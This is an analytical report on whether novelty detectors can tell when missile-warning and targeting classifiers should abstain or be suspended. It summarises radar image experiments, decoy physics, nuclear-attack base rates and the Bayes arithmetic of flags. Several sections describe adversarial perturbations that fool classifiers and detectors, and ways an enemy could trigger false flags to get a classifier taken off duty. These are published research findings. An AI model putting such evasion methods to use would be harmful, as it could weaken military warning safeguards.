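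Flags were more informative on measured images taken from a shallow angle, where all four networks were wrong 1.6 to 2.7 times as often on flagged images as on accepted ones. Network D made 172 errors on these 1,345 images. Abstaining on every flagged image would have prevented 96 of those errors, but it would also have discarded 336 correct answers.

On steep-angle images, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. The detector flagged 95.6% of the images for network D, which classified 80.7% of the whole set correctly, and 87.7% for network A, which classified only 26.3% correctly. The accuracies on accepted images are not very informative because each is based on only 5 to 21 images.

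Across all 50 networks, the share of images accepted as familiar correlated significantly with accuracy only for measured images from a shallow angle, and that correlation was weak (about 0.36). For steep-angle images, the correlation was close to zero. These correlations compare different networks on the same images, but an officer responsible for a classifier's duty status would watch one network as conditions change.

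That comparison is also discouraging, because the detector flagged a larger share of the images that network A classified more accurately. It flagged 66% of plain simulated images, where the network's accuracy was 98%, and 30% of measured images from a shallow angle, where accuracy was 69%. An officer who suspended the classifier when more than half of its inputs raised flags would have suspended it on the simulated images and kept using it on the measured ones, where it was wrong about three times in ten.

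The result comes from one detector on small networks, and the heavy training noise may have made plain images look unusually strange. The team reports that a second method gave similar results, but has not yet published them. The detector did flag all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise, so it works for inputs unrelated to the task. The evidence against it comes from images of known targets under changed conditions, which a targeting classifier is bound to encounter.

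### The conflict between generalising and flagging

Engineers want a classifier to generalise, which means giving right answers under conditions absent from its training. The better it generalises, the more often a novelty flag will mark an input that it classifies correctly. The noise in the radar experiment probably trained the networks to ignore backgrounds and individual pixels, which would explain why they performed well on images that the detector flagged as novel.

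Training a network to flag novelties can also make it generalise less well. When Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, it improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The network had learned to assign low confidence to a wide range of unusual images, including some it could otherwise have classified.

*The Best of Both Worlds (2024)* gives a theoretical reason for this trade-off. It proves that, for softmax detectors, error on inputs with changed appearance cannot fall below a minimum, which rises as training makes the network better at flagging new classes. The paper calls this the "sensitive-robust dilemma".

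Better generalisation may also weaken novelty detection. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection (2025)* found that, with some methods, giving an image model more familiar training examples did not consistently improve its novelty detection. The paper suggests this may be because models that generalise strongly also become overconfident and assign unfamiliar objects to known classes. If so, a warning classifier that handles tracks from new satellites well might also be more likely to assign a new weapon to an existing category.

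*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection (2026)* argues against flagging only new classes and expecting the classifier to handle every change of appearance, because some changes leave the task without a clear answer. For example, if a sensor fault removes the part of a track that distinguishes a missile from a reflection, the right label still exists but can't be determined from the input. The classifier should then abstain, even though the class is familiar. The paper acknowledges that no universal line separates such changes from harmless ones.

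Separate monitors for the input and the classifier could ease the conflict, since one network would no longer have to be both sensitive and robust. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the approved range. Another compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. A third checks the network's internal numbers for signs of error.

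An alarm based on the network's features doesn't show whether the input is odd or the network has misread it. In missile warning, operators could check the satellite and viewing angle without a learned detector. This would identify many covariate shifts, but not a new missile seen by an existing satellite.

### Broad pretraining

One objection to the dog example is that nobody should rely on a network that has seen only airplanes, cats and trucks. A network pretrained on many kinds of image learns features that separate dogs from cats, even if engineers later give it only three labels. Li and colleagues accept that this helps. Among 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected novelties better, and the choice of pretraining data made a large difference for the most accurate ones.

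However, detection improved most when the pretraining data included images from the same collection as the novel ones, which were therefore not entirely new to the network. Pretraining on tracks of many countries' missiles could help a warning classifier in the same way, but its developers could not include tracks of a missile that an adversary had kept secret.

More data of the same kind may even make detection worse. Disagreement among an ensemble's models shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, adding familiar examples made a related method worse at detecting novelties.

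### Predicting errors directly

Engineers who want to catch wrong answers can choose a score by how well it predicts them. Predicting errors this way is called failure prediction, and using the score to decide when to abstain is called selective prediction. AUROC is then the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the score separated right from wrong answers perfectly, a classifier that is right 90% of the time could answer 90% of its cases without error and abstain on the rest.

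Plain softmax confidence predicts wrong answers surprisingly well. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 20 scores on ImageNet classes under 77 changes of appearance, such as blur, fog and artistic renderings. On one widely used network, softmax had an average AUROC of 85.4%. The nearest-neighbour method from the radar experiment had 49.4%, no better than guessing, although it reached 68.4% on another network.

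Distance can add a little to softmax. Shin and Kim removed the directions in which the features varied most, which largely repeat what softmax already captures, and measured how unusual the remainder was for the predicted class. Combining this measure with softmax almost never lowered the AUROC, and raised it from 83.2% to 84.1% on the network where softmax was weakest. But the combined score cannot catch an input that looks typical of the wrong class, such as a missile whose track closely matches a common kind of false track.

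A simpler combination of novelty and confidence scores can predict errors less well than confidence alone. In a small experiment on familiar photographs, *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) found that softmax confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 82.2% for distance from the centre of the predicted class. Adding that distance to a combination of confidence measures lowered the combination's AUROC from 92.4% to 88.1%.

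Gogulapati also used labelled examples to put a statistical limit on the error rate among accepted answers. If a classifier gets all n accepted test cases right, its true error rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence. For a limit of 5%, n must be at least 59, and more if the classifier makes any mistakes or the engineers try several thresholds. This limit is closer to a measure of fitness than a limit on false novelty flags is. But like the conformal guarantee, it can fail when conditions change, and there are no labelled tracks of a missile that has never flown.

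Shifts also make the scores less reliable. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested selective classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital outside the training data. As the shift grew, the classifiers became worse at abstaining on the inputs they would get wrong, and became "over-confidently wrong".

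Lowering every confidence score without changing their order does not solve this, because the same wrong answers still rank above the same right ones. Better results require a new ranking, for example from an ensemble or from a separate model trained to predict when the classifier is right. The separate model learns from the classifier's past mistakes, however, and there are none yet for a new weapon.

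Novelty scores can still help when used alongside error scores. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) gave each classifier two thresholds, so that it answered only when the input seemed familiar and the answer seemed reliable. On test sets that mixed familiar images with new classes, using both scores worked better than using one. The novelty score helped considerably when the new classes were very different from the training data, but added little when they were similar to it.

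## Look-alike targets, decoys and deliberate deception

Novelty detectors do best on inputs that look nothing like the training data, such as random noise. But an enemy trying to get a weapon past a classifier will make the weapon resemble something in the training data, and detectors are weakest against such inputs.

The harm a look-alike does depends on what it resembles. A warning classifier that only sorts tracks into "real" and "false" will correctly label a new missile "real" if it looks like an old one, so it does no harm if the out-of-distribution detector fails to flag the missile as new. If the new missile looks like a common kind of false track, the classifier will label it "false", and the detector will probably accept it as familiar for the same reason. For a targeting classifier, the worst case may be a civilian truck that looks like a missile launcher.

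### Unfamiliar vehicles in radar images

The most detailed test on military vehicles comes from *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), a study at the Air Force Research Laboratory. A network first learned general features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them showing ships. A small classifier then used those features to recognise seven types of military vehicle, learning from only 1 to 25 labelled images of each. Three other types, left out of training, served as near novelties. Inkawhich averaged the results over 250 runs, choosing the seven types at random.

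The detector used a version of the softmax score. Inkawhich tested it with and without outlier exposure, using the mostly ship images as the outliers. With 25 examples per class, the AUROC was:

| Unfamiliar input | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Simulated vehicles, three backgrounds | 52.5–68.3% | 87.2–97.3% |
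| Military vehicles left out of training | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Outlier exposure improved the detector's performance on noise from worse than guessing to nearly perfect. It added only 2.3 points for the left-out vehicles, probably because pictures of ships contain little information about how one armoured vehicle differs from another. At 84.0%, a left-out vehicle scored as more familiar than a known one in about one comparison in six.

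The AUROC for left-out vehicles rose from 56.0% with one labelled example per class to 84.0% with 25. It was still rising at that point, so a programme with thousands of images of each vehicle might do better.

The problem became harder when Inkawhich changed the viewing angle. The classifier had trained on images taken from 17 degrees above the horizon. At 30 degrees, known vehicles received low familiarity scores that overlapped with those of vehicles left out of training. A threshold strict enough to catch unfamiliar vehicles would therefore also flag most known ones from the new angle, and a looser threshold would miss many unfamiliar ones.

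The Navy and Air Force experiment in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* supports the same conclusion, since its detector flagged most images of known vehicles taken from about 30 degrees. It still flagged 65–83% of them when the team measured the distance to the hundredth-nearest training example instead of the nearest.

Performance also depends on which vehicles are unfamiliar. In *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, Lee and Kim (2024) trained a network on five of the same ten vehicle types and treated the other five as unknown. When the known types were a howitzer, an infantry fighting vehicle and three wheeled armoured vehicles, softmax scores separated known from unknown fairly well. Lee and Kim then swapped the groups and trained the network on two tanks, a bulldozer, a truck and an anti-aircraft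 gun. The boundary between known and unknown became much less distinct, although the best threshold hardly moved.

A detector tuned on captured or simulated vehicles may therefore be unreliable on the next one. Lee and Kim suggest scoring the differences between pairs of feature lists, which cancels out background that the images share, and they report steadier results. There is little other work to compare these studies with. According to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of the field, novelty detection in remote sensing has received relatively little attention.

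### Newer tests on aircraft and drones

Recent results on other sensors look better at first. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used simulated range profiles of aircraft, which record how strongly an aircraft reflects radar at each distance along the line of sight. Every profile also contained one to four kinds of jamming, and the network separated the aircraft's echo from the jamming before classifying it. With nine known types of aircraft and three unknown ones, the detector had an AUROC of 90.5% and accepted 99.75% of known aircraft.

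That is impressive under jamming, but the network had trained on the same four kinds of jamming, so the test did not cover unfamiliar jamming. It also used the same three unknown aircraft types throughout, and Lee and Kim's results suggest that another three might have given a different figure. A threshold lenient enough to accept nearly every known aircraft will also miss more of the unknown ones.

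Out-of-distribution detection has given encouraging results on real drone signals. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, used radio recordings of 24 types of drone, 18 known and 6 unknown. They set a separate limit on the Mahalanobis distance for each known type, three standard deviations above that type's average, and report that the detector rejected the unknown drones. They tested only one division into known and unknown types. More importantly for military use, nothing suggests that any of these drones was built to imitate another's radio signal.

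The drone study also shows that teaching a classifier new types can make it fail on the old ones. When the researchers updated their network using only the new drones, its accuracy on the old ones fell to zero. Including five stored examples of each old type in the update restored that accuracy to 100%.

Photographs of aircraft are a harder test because many variants differ only in small details. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained classifiers on 50 variants and tested them on 50 others. They focused on unknown aircraft that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence. A system that refers only doubtful answers to a person would not refer these cases.

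With a strong modern network, the softmax detector accepted 87% of these aircraft as familiar, and the energy detector accepted 98%. With an older network, the figures were 48% and 93%. Upgrading to the modern network made recognition of the known aircraft far more accurate but also made this kind of error more common.

These percentages cover only the aircraft that the model classified with high confidence, so they overstate the risk from unknown aircraft in general. In a similar test on birds, the softmax detector accepted 44% of the high-confidence unknowns but only 16% of all unknowns.

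Chen and colleagues proposed a stricter test. Their detector checks whether an input is close to the training examples of the predicted class and clearly closer to them than to any other class, whether most of its neighbours belong to that class, and whether that class's centre is clearly the nearest. The detector uses the weakest of these four results, so passing one check can't make up for failing another. It combines this result with a measure of how far the input's features depart from the general pattern of the known data.

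The new detector accepted only 7% of the high-confidence unknown aircraft, but it also rejected 70% of the known ones. A targeting classifier that abstained on that many familiar aircraft would be of little use.

### Why no score can expose a perfect decoy

In all these tests, the unfamiliar objects resembled known ones by accident. A decoy resembles a real weapon because somebody designed it to.

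Any detector that relies on a sensor computes its score from what that sensor measures about an object. If a decoy and a warhead produce the same measurements, the detector gives both the same score, whatever formula it uses. This differs from the failure Li and colleagues found with dogs and cats, whose features overlapped but whose images contained differences that a better network could have found.

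Real decoys are imperfect, and real measurements are noisy, so it's more useful to compare two probability distributions. Let P describe the measurements of real warheads and Q those of decoys. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of measurements. The measurements that a detector flags form one such set. So if the detector flags a share α of real warheads, then

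share of decoys flagged ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

With a distance of 10% and a false-flag rate of 5%, no detector can catch more than 15% of the decoys.

Suppose a sensor takes one measurement, which follows a bell curve, and decoys average half a standard deviation higher than real targets. If each test wrongly flags 5% of real targets, a test for high values catches about 13% of decoys. A novelty detector, which flags unusual values in either direction, catches about 8%.

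If the sensor takes sixteen independent measurements, each off by the same half a standard deviation, the test designed for this decoy catches it 64% of the time, but a detector based on overall distance catches it only about 17% of the time. More measurements help the defender, but they help much less when the defender doesn't already know how the decoy differs, which is the situation novelty detectors are meant for.

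### Warheads and decoys in space

Missile defence has faced this problem for decades. Aftergood (2016), in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*, quotes the summary of a classified report by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government. The panel uses "discrimination" more narrowly than Strategic Command does, to mean distinguishing warheads in mid-flight from the harmless objects around them, which include decoys and the debris that normally accompanies a missile.

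The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains why it is hard to tell a warhead from decoys and debris. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. On a flight from North Korea to the United States, the warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and re-enters the atmosphere for about the last minute. Because space has no air resistance, light decoys, spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation follow the same trajectory as the warhead.

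The reason is that mass cancels out of the equation of motion. An object at position r from the centre of the Earth accelerates at

a = −GM r / |r|³

where G is the gravitational constant and M is the mass of the Earth. The object's own mass does not appear. A balloon and a warhead released at the same point with the same velocity therefore stay together, and a classifier that uses only their tracks can't tell them apart. Nor can a novelty detector that scores those tracks.

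In the atmosphere, drag slows a light decoy faster than a heavy warhead of the same shape and size. The rate of slowing is ρv²CA / 2m, where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C the drag coefficient (which depends on shape), A the cross-sectional area and m the mass. A balloon with the warhead's shape and size but a hundredth of its mass therefore slows a hundred times as fast. But according to the American Physical Society, the air is thick enough to separate light decoys from the warhead only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes.

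In space, sensors can also measure properties such as temperature and radar reflections, but an attacker can alter those too. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists modifications to the warhead itself alongside payloads designed to confuse sensors. So an attacker can disguise a warhead as a decoy, as well as making decoys that look like warheads.

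The quality of actual decoys is uncertain. US intelligence judged in 1999 that Russia and China had each developed numerous countermeasures and were probably willing to sell the technology. In June 2024 North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with three separately guided warheads and a decoy, although South Korean video suggests the test probably failed.

Experts also disagree about how well the defence copes. The American Physical Society concluded that no system has been shown to work against realistic intercontinental threats, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* draws on that study to argue that interception in space is vulnerable to countermeasures. The US Missile Defense Agency rejected an earlier version of the society's conclusion, citing a favourable report from the Pentagon's tester and recent successful tests, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile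 defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). Those tests are evidence against the society's conclusion only if the targets carried decoys as good as an enemy's.

Decoys of this kind are a bigger problem for missile defence than for launch warning. Infrared satellites detect the burning rocket before it can release balloons into space, so balloons cannot hide the launch from a classifier like Northrop Grumman's. But they can cause errors in a radar classifier that estimates how many warheads are coming, and a novelty detector on that classifier would offer little protection.

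### Inputs altered to deceive the software

An enemy can also exploit the software's weaknesses. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that cause a wrong answer. The changes are often too small for a person to notice.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested whether 16 post-hoc novelty detectors could detect such changes. They altered images to fool the classifier, without trying to fool the detectors. One kind of alteration fooled a widely used ImageNet network on 99.97% of images. The softmax score then had an AUROC of 4%, meaning there was only a 4% chance that it would rate an original image as more familiar than an altered one, probably because the alterations made the network very confident in its wrong answers.

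The Mahalanobis distance detected this kind of alteration almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.95%, but it scored 53% and 49% on two other kinds, about the same as guessing. Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate, though two based on the Mahalanobis distance worked some of the time.

Detectors do even worse when the changes are aimed at them. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, altered unfamiliar images to look familiar and familiar images to look unfamiliar. No pixel changed by more than about 3% of its range, or half that for larger photographs. The average AUROC over 15 pairs of image collections was:

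| Detector | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Best on unaltered images | 93.4% | 1.6% |
| Best earlier detector designed to resist alteration | 82.1% | 44.4% |
| Mirzaei and Mathis's own detector | 82.0% | 74.0% |

An AUROC of 1.6% means the detector ranked almost every pair of familiar and unfamiliar inputs the wrong way round. An officer who relied on its flags would have trusted the classifier on the unfamiliar inputs and stopped using it on the familiar ones.

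These tests favour the attacker, who has full knowledge of the network and can set the value of every pixel. An enemy facing a secret missile-warning classifier would have neither advantage and would have to alter physical objects or signals to change the sensor's readings. Secrecy is only a partial defence, though, because alterations designed for one network often work on others, as Lorenz and colleagues point out.

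Ordinary noise can cause much of the harm that a deliberate attack does, and it requires no knowledge of the network. On one pair of image collections, the detector that performed best on unaltered images fell from an AUROC of 100% to 57.7% when random noise was added, while Mirzaei and Mathis's detector fell only from 88.2% to 84.3%. A noisy sensor or crude jamming might therefore weaken a novelty detector even if nobody designed an attack on it.

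### Making ordinary scenes look strange

Under the proposal, the classifier abstains on every flagged input, and an officer may take it out of service if flags accumulate. An enemy could exploit this by making familiar inputs look unfamiliar, so that the classifier abstains or is taken out of service even though it might have classified every one of them correctly.

An enemy could get a classifier suspended by making a small share of its inputs look strange. Suppose the classifier receives 1,000 inputs a day and its detector wrongly flags 5% of them. The officer expects about 50 flags, give or take 14 on most days, and suspends the classifier at 80. An enemy who makes 40 more inputs look strange, 4% of the total, can usually trigger the suspension. Making something look strange is also easier than imitating a weapon, because a good imitation has to match every feature the detector uses, while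 one odd feature may be enough to raise a flag.

Tightening the threshold to catch look-alikes makes it easier for an adversary to get ordinary inputs flagged as out-of-distribution. More of those inputs will lie just inside the threshold, where a small disturbance can push them out.

An enemy might also trigger flags repeatedly in peacetime so that people learn to ignore them. In War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on sensors for nuclear explosions, argued that human operators will be reluctant to declare an emergency if they have been "burned by false alarms unknowingly contrived by the enemy." They also described the opposite trick, in which an enemy persuades operators that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite.

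Engineers can stop the flags by adding the strange inputs to the training data as harmless events, but the detector will then accept similar inputs in future. A weapon whose track resembles those events could pass as familiar. An enemy that staged enough unusual but harmless events could, in effect, choose what the detector learns to accept.

A deliberately induced flag can still be correct. If someone is jamming a radar, conditions really have changed, and the officer ought to know. Forty strange tracks from one region in one hour are useful intelligence, even if the classifier labelled them all correctly. The danger is a rule that suspends the classifier before anyone has asked what caused the flags. The personnel program avoids this by leaving the decision to a certifying official, who can consider whether a report is malicious.

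### Defences and what they cost

The main defence against altered inputs is robust training, which includes altered examples in the training data. Mirzaei and Mathis combined this with a final stage designed to make small disturbances die away and with artificial outliers generated from improbable regions of the feature space. Their detector did worse on unaltered images, with an average AUROC of 82.0%, compared with 93.4% for the best conventional detector.

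The trade-off is starker at a fixed threshold. On one pair of similar image collections, the conventional detector had an FPR95 of 0.2% on unaltered images and 99.2% on altered ones, while the robust detector had 39.3% and 45.2%. Taken at face value, these figures mean the robust detector misses fewer unfamiliar inputs overall only if more than about 42% of them have been altered. That assumption would be strange for sensor faults and new viewing angles, but it is reasonable for an enemy's weapon because the enemy decides whether to disguise it.

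A certified bound offers more than a good test result. It is a proof that no sufficiently small change to an input can reverse the detector's decision. Suppose engineers can show that the familiarity score never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input:

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

If the score s(x) changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, an input that scores below the threshold t stays flagged under any change smaller than (t − s(x)) / L. For example, if L is 2, the threshold is −6 and the input scores −10, the input stays flagged under any change smaller than 2 units.

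The same inequality limits how well the detector can distinguish look-alikes. If a decoy's measurements differ from a warhead's by only a tenth of a unit, their scores can differ by at most 0.2. Making L smaller strengthens the guarantee against small alterations but forces the detector to give similar objects even closer scores. The guarantee for a novel object also can't extend past the nearest input that the detector accepts, so it is weakest for novel objects that closely resemble accepted ones. Mirzaei and Mathis draw on a theorem about stable systems, but it gives no guaranteed distance for a particular image, and their evidence of robustness comes from tests.

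Extra sensor bands address decoys more directly by adding measurements that a decoy has to match. In a single infrared band, a small hot object and a large cool one can look equally bright. Comparing two bands helps reveal the temperature, so a decoy that matches only the brightness may stand out. A second type of sensor can go further by measuring something that depends on different physics.

More bands also bring more false novelty flags. If four bands vary independently and each has a detector that wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, 18.5% of those inputs will trigger at least one detector. To bring the total back to 5%, operators would have to limit each detector to about 1.3%, and each would then miss more novelties that show up only in its band.

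## Why a real nuclear attack would look unfamiliar

A real nuclear attack would be unfamiliar to a warning classifier even without decoys or disguises, because nobody has sensor data from such an attack. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group on policy for autonomous weapons, argued in a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* that this lack of data makes an AI system likely to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. The failure might also surprise people, because they would have learned to trust the software after years of accurate peacetime results.

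Scharre also argued that AI cannot adapt to novelty, which is true of a classifier with a fixed list of answers but too sweeping for AI in general. Human analysts have never seen a nuclear attack either, but they can reason about what one would involve.

### What a classifier can learn from

Developers do have data on plenty of real launches. In July 2025 the commander of Space Operations Command said that the U.S. Space Force unit responsible for missile warning had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. Harmless events are useful too, as examples of what a missile does not look like. Albon notes that the retired Defense Support Program satellites detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions. They also detected Iraqi missiles in 1991.

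Tests and space launches provide examples of large rockets, usually one at a time. In May 2026, Vandenberg Space Force Base in California launched an unarmed Minuteman III intercontinental missile and a space rocket within four hours of each other. The U.S. Space Force's *Vandenberg executes back-to-back space, ICBM launches as operations deputy marks final mission* (2026) compares that pace to the Cold War.

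Regional wars provide large numbers of real missile launches. In April 2024 Iran launched about 300 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones at Israel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. American warning crews used what they learned to write new training scenarios and upgrade their software. When Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles that October, the largest such attack up to then, the crews had better data and longer warning times, they said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*. The 2026 war with Iran added more launches. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) reports that the head of US Space Command said his systems were detecting them quickly. In June, Iran fired nearly 30 more missiles at Israel, according to Space War's *Israel military says Iran fired nearly 30 missiles since Sunday*.

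The improvement between April and October 2024 is good evidence that experience of one attack helps with the next. Nuclear warning systems have no earlier attack to learn from, and more data from other kinds of launches may not make up for that. *O-RAN-Native Jamming Detection Under Network Heterogeneity* (2026), a study of jamming in mobile networks, shows why the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Detectors trained in one environment caught only about 29% of the jamming when its bursts varied in length. Training on data from several environments restored their performance almost completely, but only because those data included similar bursts.

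### How a large attack would differ

The most obvious difference is the number of missiles. Russia or China could fire far larger volleys than Iran did (*From Iran to Golden Dome*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). An attacker trying to destroy missiles in their silos would also want to launch most of its own missiles within minutes, before the other side could respond. The closest rehearsal was in August 1991, when a Soviet submarine fired all sixteen of its missiles in under four minutes.

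Flight paths would differ too. American test missiles normally fly west from California across the Pacific, and many Russian ones fly east across Russia to Kamchatka. Russian missiles aimed at the United States would cross the Arctic. Submarines could fire from parts of the ocean where satellites have recorded few launches, and their missiles could fly lower, faster paths than usual.

Some sensors might already be out of action when a nuclear attack begins. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) assumed that nuclear use would most likely grow out of a major conventional war. Such a war can damage the warning system before any nuclear missile is launched. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at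 least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites, including key radars. The Aviationist (2026) reported that photographs published by Al Jazeera show damage to a missile-warning radar in Qatar, though not its full extent. A classifier that had always received data from both satellites and radar might then have to work with satellite data alone.

Nuclear explosions would change the signals surviving sensors receive. An explosion high in the atmosphere knocks electrons off air molecules, and the free electrons absorb and bend radar waves. The absorption, in decibels, falls roughly with the square of the radar's frequency, so a 440-megahertz warning radar would lose about 500 times as many decibels as a 10-gigahertz radar along the same path. The heated air also glows in the infrared, which can hide a missile's plume, and radiation can produce false signals in a satellite's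 detectors. The United States and the Soviet Union last set off nuclear weapons at high altitude in 1962, eight years before the first Defense Support Program satellite, so there are no satellite warning records of these effects.

### One track or the whole scene

None of this necessarily makes an individual missile look strange. While its engine burns, a missile climbing straight up accelerates at

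a = (T − D)/m − g

where T is the engine's thrust, D the drag, m the missile's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The brightness of its plume depends mainly on the engine, the fuel and the altitude. How many other missiles are in the air makes no difference to any of these. If a classifier has learned to recognise a type of missile from tests, it may recognise the same type in an attack.

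Suppose an attacker launches 200 missiles of familiar types, and the novelty detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar tracks. The classifier would abstain on about ten tracks and still classify the other 190, more than enough to show that something is happening. Northrop Grumman's software for reducing false tracks also assesses the features of each track individually.

Satellites would detect the first missiles during the few minutes when their engines burn, before any of their warheads could explode. Nuclear effects would therefore mostly disturb later tracks, unless the enemy opened with a high-altitude explosion or had already attacked the sensors.

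This is the best reply to Scharre, but it has limits. Some of the missiles might be new. If several left neighbouring silos within seconds of each other, a coarse sensor might merge their plumes into one odd track. And recognising missiles is only part of judging an attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles. But Agahi argues that the software may lack the understanding of the political and military situation needed to decide whether the launch is a threat.

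A classifier that judges the whole scene would use the number, timing and origin of launches, along with the state of the sensors. It might also use intelligence about the enemy's forces. The Defense Innovation Unit's request for software that combines all these sources suggests a move toward such classifiers. A nuclear attack would be plainly out-of-distribution for this kind of classifier, because all its real data comes from peacetime or non-nuclear war.

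Analysts who expect AI to improve warning are often thinking of the easier task of classifying single tracks of known missiles. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who debated Scharre, wanted computers to classify missiles and calculate their flight paths faster. An intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive, so every minute saved would give the president longer to decide. The argument is strong for that easier task.

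Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, expects AI to speed up assessment by combining sensor data with records of past launches. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Long calls the added risk of a false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the present semi-automated system. Long also suggests adding intelligence on the readiness and patrols of an adversary's nuclear forces. Software can learn from past launches what a missile looks like, but there is no record of how readiness and patrols look just before a nuclear attack. Long's optimism is therefore better founded for launch data than for this intelligence. Participants in the roundtable for which Long wrote the essay were more cautious, and noted that using AI to combine warning data might make accidental error more likely.

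Other assessments also identify both benefits of AI and obstacles to its use. NTI (2025), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats, lists "improved warning confidence" among the opportunities from AI. SIPRI (2024), a Swedish peace research institute, says a lack of good-quality data could limit or slow AI's adoption in the nuclear domain.

McDonnell and colleagues give an example of how a whole-scene classifier could go wrong. If a headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors, the cause could be a technical fault or an attack. Software that wrongly reported an attack could push a leader towards escalation. A novelty detector could help by flagging the loss of contact as unfamiliar and making the classifier abstain instead of guessing.

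A novelty detector could not distinguish a fault from a real attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a 1983 warning partly because five missiles seemed too few for an American attack. Petrov compared the warning with his idea of a real attack. A novelty detector compares a scene with its training data, so it would probably flag both an attack by five missiles and an attack by five hundred.

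### What a flag says about the chance of attack

If the proposed fitness check uses a whole-scene novelty detector that works well, the detector will flag a real attack as unfamiliar, and the classifier will abstain during the event it was built for. The personnel program does not have this problem, because the outbreak of war is not a reason to suspend a missile officer.

Suppose the detector flags 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, and one event in a million is an attack. By Bayes' rule,

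P(attack | flag) = (0.9 × 0.000001) / (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.00009

A flagged event is therefore an attack about 9 times in 100,000. The numbers are easier to follow for an imaginary billion events:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless events | 9,999,990 | 989,999,010 | 999,999,000 |

One attack per million events is not an especially low estimate. If a warning centre handled 20,000 events a year, that rate would mean one nuclear attack every fifty years. The same problem appears in computer security, where attacks are much more common. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal traffic. With 100 normal events for every attack, it raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones.

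A flag does carry some information, since it makes an attack about 90 times as likely as before. But it raises the chance only from one in a million to 90 in a million, so nobody should treat it as an attack warning. (Routine false flags cause problems of their own, even when everyone understands this.)

The classifier abstains in 900 of the 1,000 attacks. If the detector flagged 1% of all events at random, the classifier would abstain in only ten. The better the detector is at recognising attacks as unfamiliar, the less often the classifier is available when one happens.

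The harm from abstaining depends on what the classifier would have answered. If it would have been right in 80% of the 900 flagged attacks, abstaining withholds 720 correct answers and prevents 180 attacks from being dismissed as harmless. Commanders might accept that trade because dismissing a real attack is such a serious error. But nobody can measure the true percentage without data from real attacks.

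Suppose that in a crisis, intelligence raises the chance that an event is an attack to one in a thousand. If the detector still flagged only 1% of harmless events, a flag would mean an 8% chance of attack. But a crisis would probably make harmless events look strange too, with jammed radars, missing sensors and unusual launches. If the detector flagged 30% of them, the chance of attack after a flag would be only 0.3%. A flag would therefore be weaker evidence of an attack in a crisis, when commanders would most want to know whether one was under way. An officer might also have taken the classifier off duty days earlier because the conventional war had triggered flags.

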